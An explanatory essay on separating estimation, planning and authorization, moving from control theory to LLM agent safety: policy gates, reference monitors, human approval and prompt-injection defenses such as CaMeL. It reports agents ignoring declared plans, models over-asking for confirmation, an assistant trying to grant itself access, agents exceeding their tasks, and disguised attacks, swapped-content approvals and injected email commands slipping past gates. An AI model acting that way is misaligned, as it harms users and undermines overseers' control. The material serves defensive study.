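The push cancels out of the estimation error, so the uncertainty in the cart's position afterwards is the same however hard the controller pushes. The controller can therefore ignore Σ and just bring x̂ to zero.

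The filter corrects its prediction by a fraction L of the difference between the new reading and the prediction. If M is the variance of the prediction error and V is the variance of the sensor noise, then in the long run

M = MV/(M + V) + 1, L = M/(M + V).

With V = 1 this gives M² = M + 1, so M is about 1.618 and L is about 0.618. The error variance Σ after each reading is also about 0.618.

The controller's push is u = −Kx̂. To find K, let Px² be the part of the expected future cost that depends on the current position, and let r be the weight on u² in the cost, which is 1 here. Then

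P = Pr/(P + r) + 1, K = P/(P + r).

These are the same equations with different letters, so P is about 1.618 and K about 0.618. If the cart is an estimated 2 meters from the target, the controller pushes it back by 1.24 meters.

The sensor noise V appears only in the filter's equations, and the cost weight r only in the controller's. If V rises to 4, L falls to 0.39 because the filter gives each reading less weight, but K stays at 0.618. If r rises to 4 instead, K falls to 0.39 and L doesn't change. A team could therefore replace the sensor and retune the filter without telling the controller's designers.

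The better sensor still lowers the average cost per step, which is 1.618 + Σ. That comes to 1.62 with a perfect sensor, 2.24 when V is 1 and 3.18 when V is 4.

The gain K is also the one the controller would use if it had an exact measurement of the cart's position. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, meaning that the controller acts on its best estimate as if that estimate were exact. It is a stronger property than being able to compute a belief first and a plan second, because the controller doesn't need a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

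The theorem is harder to prove for systems that run in continuous time. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) describes a common mistake in the early literature, assuming without proof that the error variance does not depend on the control. A nonlinear control rule makes the signals non-Gaussian, and a proof must rule out that such a rule extracts more information from the data than a linear one. W. M. Wonham's 1968 proof did so only under several technical conditions, one of which amounts to having as many independent measurements as state variables. Georgiou and Lindquist prove the theorem for every control rule that gives the feedback loop exactly one solution for each possible course of the noise. The problem does not arise in a step-by-step system like the cart, because a push can affect only later readings.

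### No guaranteed margin for a wrong model

The theorem assumes that the model is exact, so engineers also want a stability margin, which is how far the real system can differ from the model before the controller makes it unstable. A quadratic-cost controller that receives the full state has a large margin. *Control System Design*, by Bernhardsson and Åström, gives a range from half the modeled gain to infinity, so the motor can be half as strong as modeled, or any number of times stronger.

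Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that none of this margin is guaranteed to remain when a Kalman filter supplies the state. (LQG stands for "linear-quadratic-Gaussian".)

Doyle's counterexample is a system with two state variables, in which the real motor is m times as strong as the filter assumes. Let q be the weight on the state's deviation from its target and σ the strength of the random disturbances. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the system can be stable only if

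m < 1 + 1/(df).

When q and σ are both 1, a motor 5.6 percent too strong makes the system unstable. When both are 100, 0.7 percent is enough. Larger values shrink the margin toward zero. A motor that is too weak also causes instability, but the tolerance is somewhat wider.

Not every such design is fragile. In the cart example, the system stays stable until the motor is six times as strong as in the filter's model. Doyle showed that no guarantee covers all designs, and he concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each one. He also suggested designing the filter as if the system had extra noise, which makes the filter's estimates less accurate but may make the combined system more robust.

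The result shows that an estimator and a controller designed separately can each be optimal, and optimal together under the assumed model, yet still fail because of a small error in that model. Testing either one alone would not reveal the problem, because the instability arises in the loop between them.

### Where certainty equivalence fails

In the cart example, the controller learns no more by pushing than it would by standing still. Many actions, such as pressing a door handle, do produce information. Around 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for control that has to steer a system and investigate it at the same time.

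A small change to the cart creates such a problem. Suppose the sensor is now perfect, but the wiring may be reversed, so that x′ = x + bu + w, where b is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A planner that receives only the average value of b, which is zero, calculates that pushing is penalized and has no effect. It therefore never pushes and gets no evidence about the sign of b, while the disturbances carry the cart further and further away.

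A planner that receives both possibilities and their probabilities can calculate that a push would help identify the correct sign. A push of 2 should move the cart by +2 or −2. If disturbances have a standard deviation of 1, a single observation will then indicate the correct sign about 98 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a push of 0.1. The best push depends on how useful the information will be later, so the planner has to predict how each action will change the estimator's belief.

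Nonlinear systems can create the same dependence. Suppose the cart's sensor has a noise variance of 1 near a beacon and 4 elsewhere. The error variance settles at 0.62 if the cart stays near the beacon and at 1.56 if it stays away. The controller's choice of route now affects the error variance, so a longer route past the beacon may be worth taking.

Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 paper *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* gives a different exception. The system is linear, with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, but it has two controllers with different information. Controller A observes an object's starting position exactly but is penalized for moving it. Controller B can then move the object without penalty, but observes its new position only through a noisy sensor. The total cost is the penalty for A's move plus the square of the object's final distance from zero.

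Suppose the starting position has a standard deviation of 5, B's sensor noise has a standard deviation of 1, and A's penalty for moving the object is 0.04 times the square of the move. If each controller multiplies its observation by a constant, as the separation theorem would lead one to expect, the lowest average total penalty is 0.96. If A instead moves the object to +5 or −5, whichever is nearer, B can almost always tell which of the two positions the object is in and move it to zero. The average total penalty then falls to 0.40.

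Controller A does better by using the object's position to send B a message. A designer who worked out A's best rule without considering how B interprets positions would not find this solution. The separation theorem implicitly assumes that a controller that acts later has all the information that earlier decisions were based on, which is not true when components don't share all their evidence.

### A best guess or the whole belief

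When certainty equivalence fails, engineers can often still keep the estimator and the planner separate by passing the planner information about uncertainty as well as the best estimate. Suppose a robot's best estimate puts it half a meter from the top of a staircase. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, the robot is almost certainly safe. If the standard deviation is 0.5 meters, there is a 16 percent chance that it has already reached the edge. As in the Tiger problem, the best estimate alone does not show this difference, and the harm from falling down the stairs does not grow smoothly with the square of the error.

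A planner that receives the whole belief can respond to the difference. It can also handle the reversed wiring and the beacon, because it can calculate how each action is likely to change the belief. Kaelbling and colleagues describe this arrangement for POMDPs, and it loses nothing as long as the belief is correct and one agent holds all the evidence.

But the planner's design still depends on the sensor. In the Tiger problem, less accurate reports changed how long the agent should wait before opening a door, so a new sensor would require a new plan as well as a new filter. Passing the whole belief to the planner separates estimation from planning while the system is running, but certainty equivalence also allows them to be designed separately.

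It also takes a lot of computation, because the planner needs a good action for every belief it might encounter, and with 64 states each belief consists of 63 independent numbers.

The robot planner built by Zhao and colleagues represents each fact only as true, false or unknown. They write goals in terms of knowledge, such as "the drawer is known to be empty". An action like looking into a cup has an uncertain result, which an ordinary planning program cannot handle, so they replace it with two imaginary actions, one that always finds the cup empty and one that always finds it full. The planner picks whichever result suits its plan. The robot then looks, and if it finds something else, it plans again from the updated belief.

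With this approach, planning takes much less computation, and the robot still gathers information before acting. But the planner treats every result as available, however unlikely. If one drawer is nearby and almost certainly empty, and another is further away and probably contains the object, a planner without probabilities has no basis for preferring the second.

### Language models as planners

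In most LLM agents, the LLM is the planner, and nobody can separately inspect its model of what actions will lead to. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that such a planner needs an external check. In their earlier tests, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans could be carried out without errors and reached the goal.

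They also tested several models on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. Claude 3 Opus did best, solving 59 percent of 600 puzzles without a worked example. They then replaced the names of the objects and actions with misleading ones but left the logic unchanged. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus solved none of the renamed puzzles, and no model solved more than one. With a worked example, GPT-4 did best, solving 4 percent. Changing names makes no difference to a conventional planning program. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly retrieving plans that resembled their training data.

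Asking a model to check its own plans did not help in their experiments. When GPT-4 had to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same color, it was no better at checking colorings than at producing them. Repeated self-criticism made its results worse because it rejected some correct colorings and replaced them with wrong ones.

The proposed LLM-Modulo framework keeps the LLM as a source of ideas. The LLM writes a candidate plan, external programs called critics test it and report any faults, and the LLM tries again. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied this to travel planning, stopping when all the critics accepted the plan or after ten rounds.

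Such a loop can make a weak planner useful. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of being correct, ten attempts would produce at least one correct plan 72 percent of the time, and an exact critic would recognize it. If the LLM never produces a correct candidate, more rounds will not help. The critics also guarantee only that a plan is correct according to their model of the world. In the travel system, another LLM call translates each plan into a format that some of the critics can read, so a translation mistake could lead them to approve a plan that differs from the one the LLM wrote. Nor does the critics' approval give the agent permission to carry out a plan, since they test only whether it would work.

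Stronger models soon weakened the general claim in the paper's title that language models cannot plan. Later in 2024, in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 percent of the Blocksworld puzzles, and 52.8 percent when the puzzles used misleading names. The main argument for external critics is now that a model's remaining errors come without warning, and an exact critic would catch them.

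### Do agents follow the plans they declare?

A plan that has passed every check is useful only if the agent carries it out. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so, using three models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They took tasks from four benchmarks covering simulated housework (ALFWorld), software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and website use (Mind2Web and WebArena). They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds.

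They compared three arrangements. In one, the agent chose each action in turn without declaring a plan. In another, it first wrote a plan, which the surrounding program then included in the prompt while the agent acted step by step as before. In the third, the agent chose one of four types of plan, and a program written for that type controlled the execution:

- a predefined plan, which the agent follows without changes;
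- a sequential plan, which it can revise after each step;
- a hierarchical plan, which divides the task into subgoals for separate workers;
- a search, which carries out several candidate plans and has a judge pick the best result.

When the plan was only text in the prompt, agents usually did not follow it. A run counted as following the plan if the agent carried out every declared step that the checking program could score, in the declared order, even with other actions in between. Agents did so in 12 to 25 percent of runs on SWE-bench, 21 to 27 percent on ALFWorld, 28 to 45 percent on Mind2Web and 42 to 68 percent on WebArena, depending on the model. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven.

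These rates are approximate. Oota and colleagues asked two people to judge 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and the program's agreement with them was low (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two people agreed with each other about as little (0.35), so it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan. Departing from a plan can also be the right decision if the plan turns out to be wrong.

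The success rates on ALFWorld show what the different arrangements achieved:

| How the agent ran | DeepSeek | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, no declared plan | 44.0% | 53.5% | 11.2% |
| Step by step, with its plan in the prompt | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% |
| Predefined plan, enforced | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% |
| Sequential plan, enforced | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% |
| Hierarchical plan, enforced | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% |
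| Search | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% |
| Type of plan chosen by the model, enforced | 72.1% | 66.7% | 56.0% |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. Holding the agent to a fixed plan helped Gemma greatly, DeepSeek somewhat and Qwen hardly at all. The best results came from setups that also divided the task or tried several plans. On SWE-bench, the gains were smaller. DeepSeek solved 38.4 percent of the problems with no declared plan, 36.0 percent with its plan in the prompt and 44.2 percent with an enforced hierarchical plan.

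Search gets several attempts at each task, which gives it an advantage unrelated to planning. To control for this, Oota and colleagues gave the step-by-step agent three attempts and the same judge. Search still did better on ALFWorld, by 12 to 38 percentage points, so extra attempts explain only part of its lead.

The models' choices of plan type did no better than assigning the same mix of types to tasks at random. A language model's ratings of plan quality were also only weakly correlated with success, with correlations of at most 0.18 on ALFWorld. In the rated runs, DeepSeek's sequential plans had an average rating of 2.84 out of 3 and succeeded 64 percent of the time, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and succeeded 91 percent of the time.

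All three models are small or inexpensive, and larger models might follow their plans more closely. For agents like these, approving a declared plan gives little assurance about the actions that follow. Even runs counted as faithful could include actions missing from the plan, so an authorizer has to check each action at dispatch.

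## Authorizing actions by permission

Checking each action at dispatch is an old problem in computer security. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, but operating systems at the time could not stop a legitimate user from writing a program that read other people's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building future systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorized uses. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant defense for LLM agents.

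Anderson draws the list as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. For the office building, part of it might look like this:

| | Office door | Fire door | Parcel locker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Open | | Open, deposit |
| Cleaning robot | Open | | |
| Building manager | Open, lock | Open | Open |

An empty cell means that the monitor refuses. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

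- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, security depends on those programs too, and they need the same scrutiny as the monitor.
- It must be tamper-proof, because a user who can alter the monitor can make it approve anything.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 mainframe, failed all three. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it. An LLM would make an even worse monitor, because nobody can test it on every input and text that it reads can change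 what it does. This is a strong reason to put the authorizer in a separate, much smaller program.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) collected design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One principle, complete mediation, requires checking every access to every object. They were skeptical of saving time by remembering earlier decisions, because permissions change. If the manager withdraws the robot's clearance at noon, the robot could still get through the door on an approval remembered from the morning.

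Another principle is least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its job requires. An agent that summarizes one spreadsheet needs permission to read that file, but not the password to the company's whole drive. Least privilege limits the damage from mistakes but does not prevent them.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended denying by default, so that the rules list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. They argued that a missing permission blocks legitimate work and somebody soon complains, whereas a missing ban lets a harmful action through, possibly without anyone noticing.

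### One tool call from proposal to record

*Faramesh* gives an example in which an LLM agent proposes to send an email. The agent might write the same request in several ways, such as by listing the fields in a different order or by adding a trailing space and an empty metadata field. The system normalizes the request, which turns all the versions into the same text, and then computes a hash of that text, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Without normalization, a rule could block one version and miss another.

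Normalization must keep every detail that affects what the action does. Dropping a space is harmless in an email, but in a shell command a space can separate two file paths. If the normalizer dropped that space, the gate would check a different action from the one that will run.

The gate then computes a decision, Eval(A, P, S), from the normalized action A, the policy P and the relevant state S, such as how much money the agent has spent. The result is PERMIT, DEFER or DENY, and the same inputs always give the same result. If the gate fails, runs out of time or has no policy to apply, the result is DENY.

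The email example ends in DEFER, which suspends the action until a person responds, a time limit expires or the state changes. If a person approves the email, the approval becomes part of S and the gate evaluates the action again before the email can be sent, so a rule that someone tightened in the meantime still applies.

In security engineering, the policy decision point makes the decision and the policy enforcement point applies it, as Xi (2026) explains in *Persona—Execution Separation*. In *Faramesh*, the gate issues a signed token that contains the action's hash, the policy version and a fingerprint of the state. The program that sends the email rejects any request that lacks a matching, unexpired token. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the hash no longer matches. An identical second request does not run either, unless the policy explicitly allows repeats.

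Finally, the gate records the hash, the policy version, the state's fingerprint, the decision and the time. Each record also contains the hash of the one before it, so an altered record no longer matches the hash stored in the next. Investigators can later test a new policy on the same action without rerunning the LLM. They also need a record of the outcome, because the email server might fail after the gate has approved the message. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent policies, counts a permitted attempt against the agent's quota even when nobody knows whether it succeeded.

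*Faramesh* reports its developer's tests on a single computer. Half of the decisions took less than 2.24 milliseconds and 95 percent took less than 9.61, so speed is not a serious objection to such a gate. None of the 10,000 attempts to call a tool without going through the gate succeeded. However, the paper also reports a coverage score of 0.9993 in normal operation. It defines this score as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid token so, taken literally, 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without approval. The paper attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected, but a request that the gate refused should not count as an execution.

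A call to an email tool has a known effect, but many agents also type commands into a terminal, where the text of a command may reveal little about what it does. For example, "python3 setup.py" runs whatever code the file contains. *Tether* (2026) observes the requests that a running command makes to the operating system and infers from them whether the command reads, copies or uploads data. The exact path of the data is generally impossible to reconstruct, so *Tether* assumes the widest effects that fit what it observed. Overestimating the effects is safer than underestimating them, but it may lead to refusals of harmless commands.

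### Telling the planner the rules and enforcing them

A gate would be unnecessary if an LLM that knew the rules always kept to them. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, tested this by varying what the planner knew separately from what the runtime enforced. In their simulation, a drone searches for a victim and a rover drives to the position that the drone reports. An LLM writes the plan but cannot move either robot. A conventional program, the Robot Orchestrator, dispatches the steps. When enforcement is on, it checks the following immediately before each dispatch:

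- The robot has the requested skill.
- The arguments are valid and do not replace anything that the user specified.
- The step is the next one that the workflow allows.
- The robot's current state meets the step's preconditions.
- Any value that the step needs from earlier steps exists and is valid.

The check on values from earlier steps is necessary because nobody knows the victim's position when the LLM writes the plan. The plan contains only the instruction to drive to "victim", and the orchestrator fills in the coordinates at dispatch.

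Liu and colleagues compared four setups, all with gpt-5.4-mini as the planner. They ran each setup on 20 scenarios, twelve ordinary and eight with a deliberate fault. A robot was unavailable in four of the faulty scenarios, the user asked for a destination outside the permitted area in two, and the victim's position was missing or corrupted in the other two.

| | No skill list | Skill list in prompt | Skill list and workflow rules in prompt | Same prompt, with enforcement |
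|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid skill choices | 51% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Executable plans | 25% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Steps wrongly dispatched | 53% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Faults blocked | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Average planning time | 1.4 s | 1.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s |

The skill list greatly improved the plans, but adding the workflow rules to the prompt did not further reduce the wrong dispatches. Enforcement eliminated the wrong dispatches without blocking any ordinary mission. Without enforcement, all eight faulty steps were dispatched, and six moved a robot. Unavailable robots still received commands, and a rover with a destination outside the permitted area kept driving toward it until the mission's 300-second limit. In the other two cases, the rover stayed still only because its navigation software rejected the malformed destination.

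An LLM can write different plans from the same prompt, which might explain some of the difference between setups. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues used a second set of 20 scenarios, with software stand-ins for a humanoid robot and a four-legged one. They generated one plan per scenario and sent it through the system both with and without enforcement. The system wrongly dispatched 9 of 35 steps without enforcement and none with it.

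The count of zero wrong dispatches is unsurprising, because the checks look for the same errors that the experimenters counted. A planner that knew all the skills and rules still produced nine steps that should not have run, which is more informative. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes, but no model can check a position that does not exist yet, so some checks have to wait until dispatch.

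More information also changed the kind of mistake the LLM planner made. One request was to carry a red cube to "the rooftop helipad", which was not among the known locations. Without the skill list, the planner invented a skill that no robot had. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the invalid destination. With the workflow rules as well, it sent the robot to "dropoff", a valid location but not the requested one. Liu and colleagues call this retrieval-induced substitution, because the retrieved information turns an obvious error into a plausible one. A gate that checks only whether the skill and location exist would approve the step, but theirs refuses it because the destination differs from the one requested. They illustrate the effect with this single request and leave open how it varies between models.

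The study also used only one small model. It tested only eight faults, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that the gate blocks runs from 68 to 100 percent. Its only two trials with physical robots were ordinary deliveries, so the gate never had to stop a fault on real hardware. Most of the checks test whether a step is possible and in the right order, and only the comparison with the user's request comes close to testing whether someone authorized it.

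The test also included only the kinds of fault that the gate was built to detect, and the people who write rules cannot foresee every case. Denying by default solves part of this problem, because the gate refuses any unlisted action. It does not help when a listed action becomes harmful in unforeseen circumstances. For example, the robot may have permission to open the office door, but someone may have left a ladder behind it. *ConfGuard* covers some of these cases for agents that maintain industrial machines. It compares the values in a tool call with a calibrated physical model of the machine, so it can reject a value that comes from an approved source but is physically inconsistent.

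### Letting the model decide what needs approval

Some designs use an LLM to judge actions, because it can interpret situations that fixed rules don't mention. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested the simplest version, a prompt instruction to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra each judged 150 cases five times. The cases included ordinary work, openly dangerous commands and disguised ones, such as a command with a forbidden file path written in an unusual way.

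The models made opposite errors. GPT-6 Astra treated the words "please execute this" as authorization and never refused anything. Claude and DeepSeek often asked for confirmation of legitimate work, Claude in 28.0 percent of its responses to ordinary tasks and DeepSeek in 62.7 percent. Jing set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but a model's five responses to the same case still agreed only 49 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model.

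Across the three models, 78.1 percent of openly dangerous operations and 94.7 percent of disguised ones counted as permitted. These figures include operations for which the model asked for confirmation, on the assumption that an agent working alone would approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in 32.7 percent of all its responses, and a person might have refused many of those actions. The figures therefore apply to a system in which nobody independent answers such requests, and they do not show that the models failed to recognize the danger.

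Jing then built a system with four separate roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate allows it, refuses it or refers it to a person, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the records. Ordinary programs make the gate's decisions, so a given action gets the same decision whichever model proposed it. He tested several versions on a larger set of 313 cases, which included 117 disguised attacks that could actually run and 54 ordinary tasks:

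| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture inside a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is a boundary that the operating system enforces around a program, for example by letting it change files in only one folder. The sandbox blocked many of the disguised attacks that the gate had allowed, but it also caused all of the wrongful refusals. The gate allowed agents to write to a temporary folder and the sandbox did not, so the system approved some tasks and then could not carry them out. This conflict between the two sets of rules caused the failures measured in 6 of 54 ordinary tasks, and aligning the rules might prevent many of those failures.

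The sandbox figures in the table come from a simulation, which originally refused 20.4 percent of ordinary tasks because it misclassified some read-only operations as changes. Jing corrected this figure by reviewing each case. He also ran 94 of the attack commands in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that properly tested it, 5 (7.6 percent) had an effect. The closeness to the simulated 7.7 percent is a coincidence, because the simulation predicted 3.0 percent on the same 66 commands, and none of the attacks it predicted would succeed were among the five that did. One of those five deleted a file outside the permitted folder because the sandbox did not block deletions on a different disk volume.

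The real sandbox still made a large difference. Of the 88 commands that it had refused or could have refused, 45 changed from refused to executed when Jing switched it off, and none changed the other way. Human approval was simulated too, with every referral to a person counted as a yes. The results therefore don't measure how well people would have judged the requests.

Running the attacks also exposed mistakes that design reviews had missed. In an early version, an approval covered only the description of an action. An attacker could get approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and run the new version. In one test, this deleted a decoy file. Each approval now works only once and covers the exact bytes that will run. With another check of the bytes just before execution, the system blocked 90.3 percent of such attacks, up from 61.3 percent.

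Another bug made the gate refuse every request of certain types. It made the system look stricter, and the overall scores did not reveal it, although Saltzer and Schroeder expected people to notice wrongful refusals quickly. Until Jing added a lock, the audit trail also lost records when processes wrote to it at the same time, 9.7 percent with two processes and 31.3 percent with eight.

A gate can make an agent both safer and more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) added short programs that check a tool call's arguments against the current database before the call runs. These checks increased the share of tasks the agent completed on a benchmark that scores the final state of the database. Without them, an action that broke a rule could silently corrupt the database and make the rest of the task impossible.

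### Intent and harmful sequences

Even a correctly enforced policy may not match what people want. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people make errors when they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different specification language. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a project folder and the policy allows deletions there. The policy would let the agent delete the temporary files the user wanted removed, but also old drafts the user wanted to keep. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reported agents doing more than they were asked while staying inside their permitted workspace.

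Zhu and Wang's short-lived certificates reduce the gap by narrowing permissions for each request, but some component still has to interpret the request correctly. *Kairos* (2026) argues that because nobody can fully specify intent in advance, a monitor that can only approve or refuse will either block legitimate work or let attacks through. It proposes holding back an action's effects until the system has checked them. The agent works on a copy of the files, and the system then applies or discards the changes.

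Holding back works well for files but less well for messages to other people, because nobody can undo a sent email. The system can delay the email, but an agent that needs a reply to continue has to wait too.

Checking actions one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several steps. An agent allowed to issue refunds of up to $100 without approval could issue 50 refunds of $99, totaling $4,950, without any of them exceeding the limit. Similarly, an agent with permission to read customer records and send email could use the two together to leak the records. A misleading document could steer it into doing so with the user's own credentials.

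To catch such sequences, the gate has to take past actions into account. In *Faramesh*, the state S can include total spending, so a rule can cap the day's refunds at $500 as well as each refund at $100. *Agenra* supports rules about quotas and the order of calls, such as a ban on sending email after reading customer records. That ban would prevent the leak, but it would also stop the agent from reading a customer's record and then emailing an answer to that customer's question. Such rules also catch only sequences that someone anticipated. A gate that tracks each agent separately can miss harm spread across several agents. Jing excluded cooperation between agents from his tests, but cites an industry analysis warning that agents can defeat the separation of duties by approving one another's requests.

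### Asking a person

When the rules don't settle a case, the usual fallback is to ask someone. This works only if the person has time to think and enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports about agents and file systems, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports fell into both groups.

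Even people who read the prompts tend to become less careful. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and proposes something harmful once in a five-day week, the reviewer has to spot one harmful request among 1,000. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may reflect habit, so it is weak evidence that the agent deserves wider permissions. Refusing a request may not prevent the action, because agents often look for another way to do the same thing.

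Experienced users may also supervise differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users more often approved actions automatically but also more often interrupted the agent. Watching and interrupting can catch a harmful sequence that looks harmless when each approval prompt is considered separately, though it cannot undo an irreversible step the agent has already taken.

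Products can reduce the burden by asking users for approval less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut the number of permission prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. This is safe only if the sandbox's limits are correct. Other products ask the user to approve a whole plan once. This is a weak safeguard for agents like those Oota and colleagues tested, which usually did not follow a plan given only as text in the prompt.

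Users can also write permission rules in advance, but those rules may not fit what the agent is doing later. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposed designs and 5 commercial agents, which found that current systems often make users choose between repeated prompts and automated review that they cannot inspect. In a separate benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests, automated review missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

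*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that the prompts that remain show whether the user could recover from the action. This would help a reviewer spend time on a permanent deletion instead of a change that is easy to reverse. The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers. In Jing's design, a request that gets no reply within a fixed time counts as refused. This may leave the agent idle overnight, but it prevents the agent from taking the action without approval.

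## Keeping what an agent reads from widening what it may do

An authorizer may need to know who asked for an LLM agent's action before approving it. The user's request, an email the agent has opened and a web page it found all reach the model as text in one prompt. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that an LLM has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Someone can therefore redirect the agent by writing commands into an email that should only inform it, which security researchers call prompt injection.

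The email is an observation, so it should change only the agent's belief. An injected command changes the plan directly, and if an LLM also decides what the agent may do, the command can change that decision too.

Training can make models more resistant to prompt injection, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that such training imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, but an LLM has no separate channel for data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the agency's view that prompt injection may never be as preventable as SQL injection.

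### The confused deputy

The NCSC recommends treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

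The check worked as designed, but it tested only the compiler's permissions, not the user's. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own license and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user could then direct output only to files for which they held a capability.

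An LLM agent that reads a stranger's email while holding the user's credentials is in the same position as the compiler. The Record reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to LLMs. A programmer can give each of the compiler's two writing routines its own capability, but an LLM has no separate routines for the user's instructions and the stranger's, so the program around the LLM has to keep them apart.

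Least privilege also helps, whether or not there is an attacker. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala describes a test in which an assistant was supposed to file requests for access to a dashboard. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. Vuppala recommends giving the agent a connection that can only check access and letting only a separate service grant it. An attacker who injects a command can still try to use whatever authority the agent has left.

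### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two LLMs. One can call tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a system that uses this idea and adds an interpreter, a program that runs the plan line by line. According to Xi's summary, the interpreter attaches information to each value and enforces rules based on that information.

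Suppose a user writes, "Summarize my three latest emails and send the summary to Dana," and one of those emails contains a command to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. A system like CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

1. The planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarized, looks up Dana's address in the user's contacts and sends her the summary.
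2. The interpreter fetches the emails and stores them under a name such as "emails". The planning model does not see the text.
3. The interpreter gives the emails to the reading model. The injected command may distort the summary, but the reading model has no tool for forwarding anything.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from the emails and that the address came from the contacts.
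5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. For example, the policy might require that the address come from the request or the contacts, and that Dana be allowed to see what the emails contain. If the check fails, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

The emails cannot add a step, because the plan was complete before the system opened them. They can still affect the values that pass through the plan, so the interpreter tracks where each value came from.

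The reading model does part of the state estimation, the planning model proposes actions, and the interpreter authorizes them. Unlike the planners described earlier, this planning model does not receive the estimator's findings. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's plan as unable to depend on what the tools return. Such a plan would therefore not suit a request such as "do whatever Alice's email asks".

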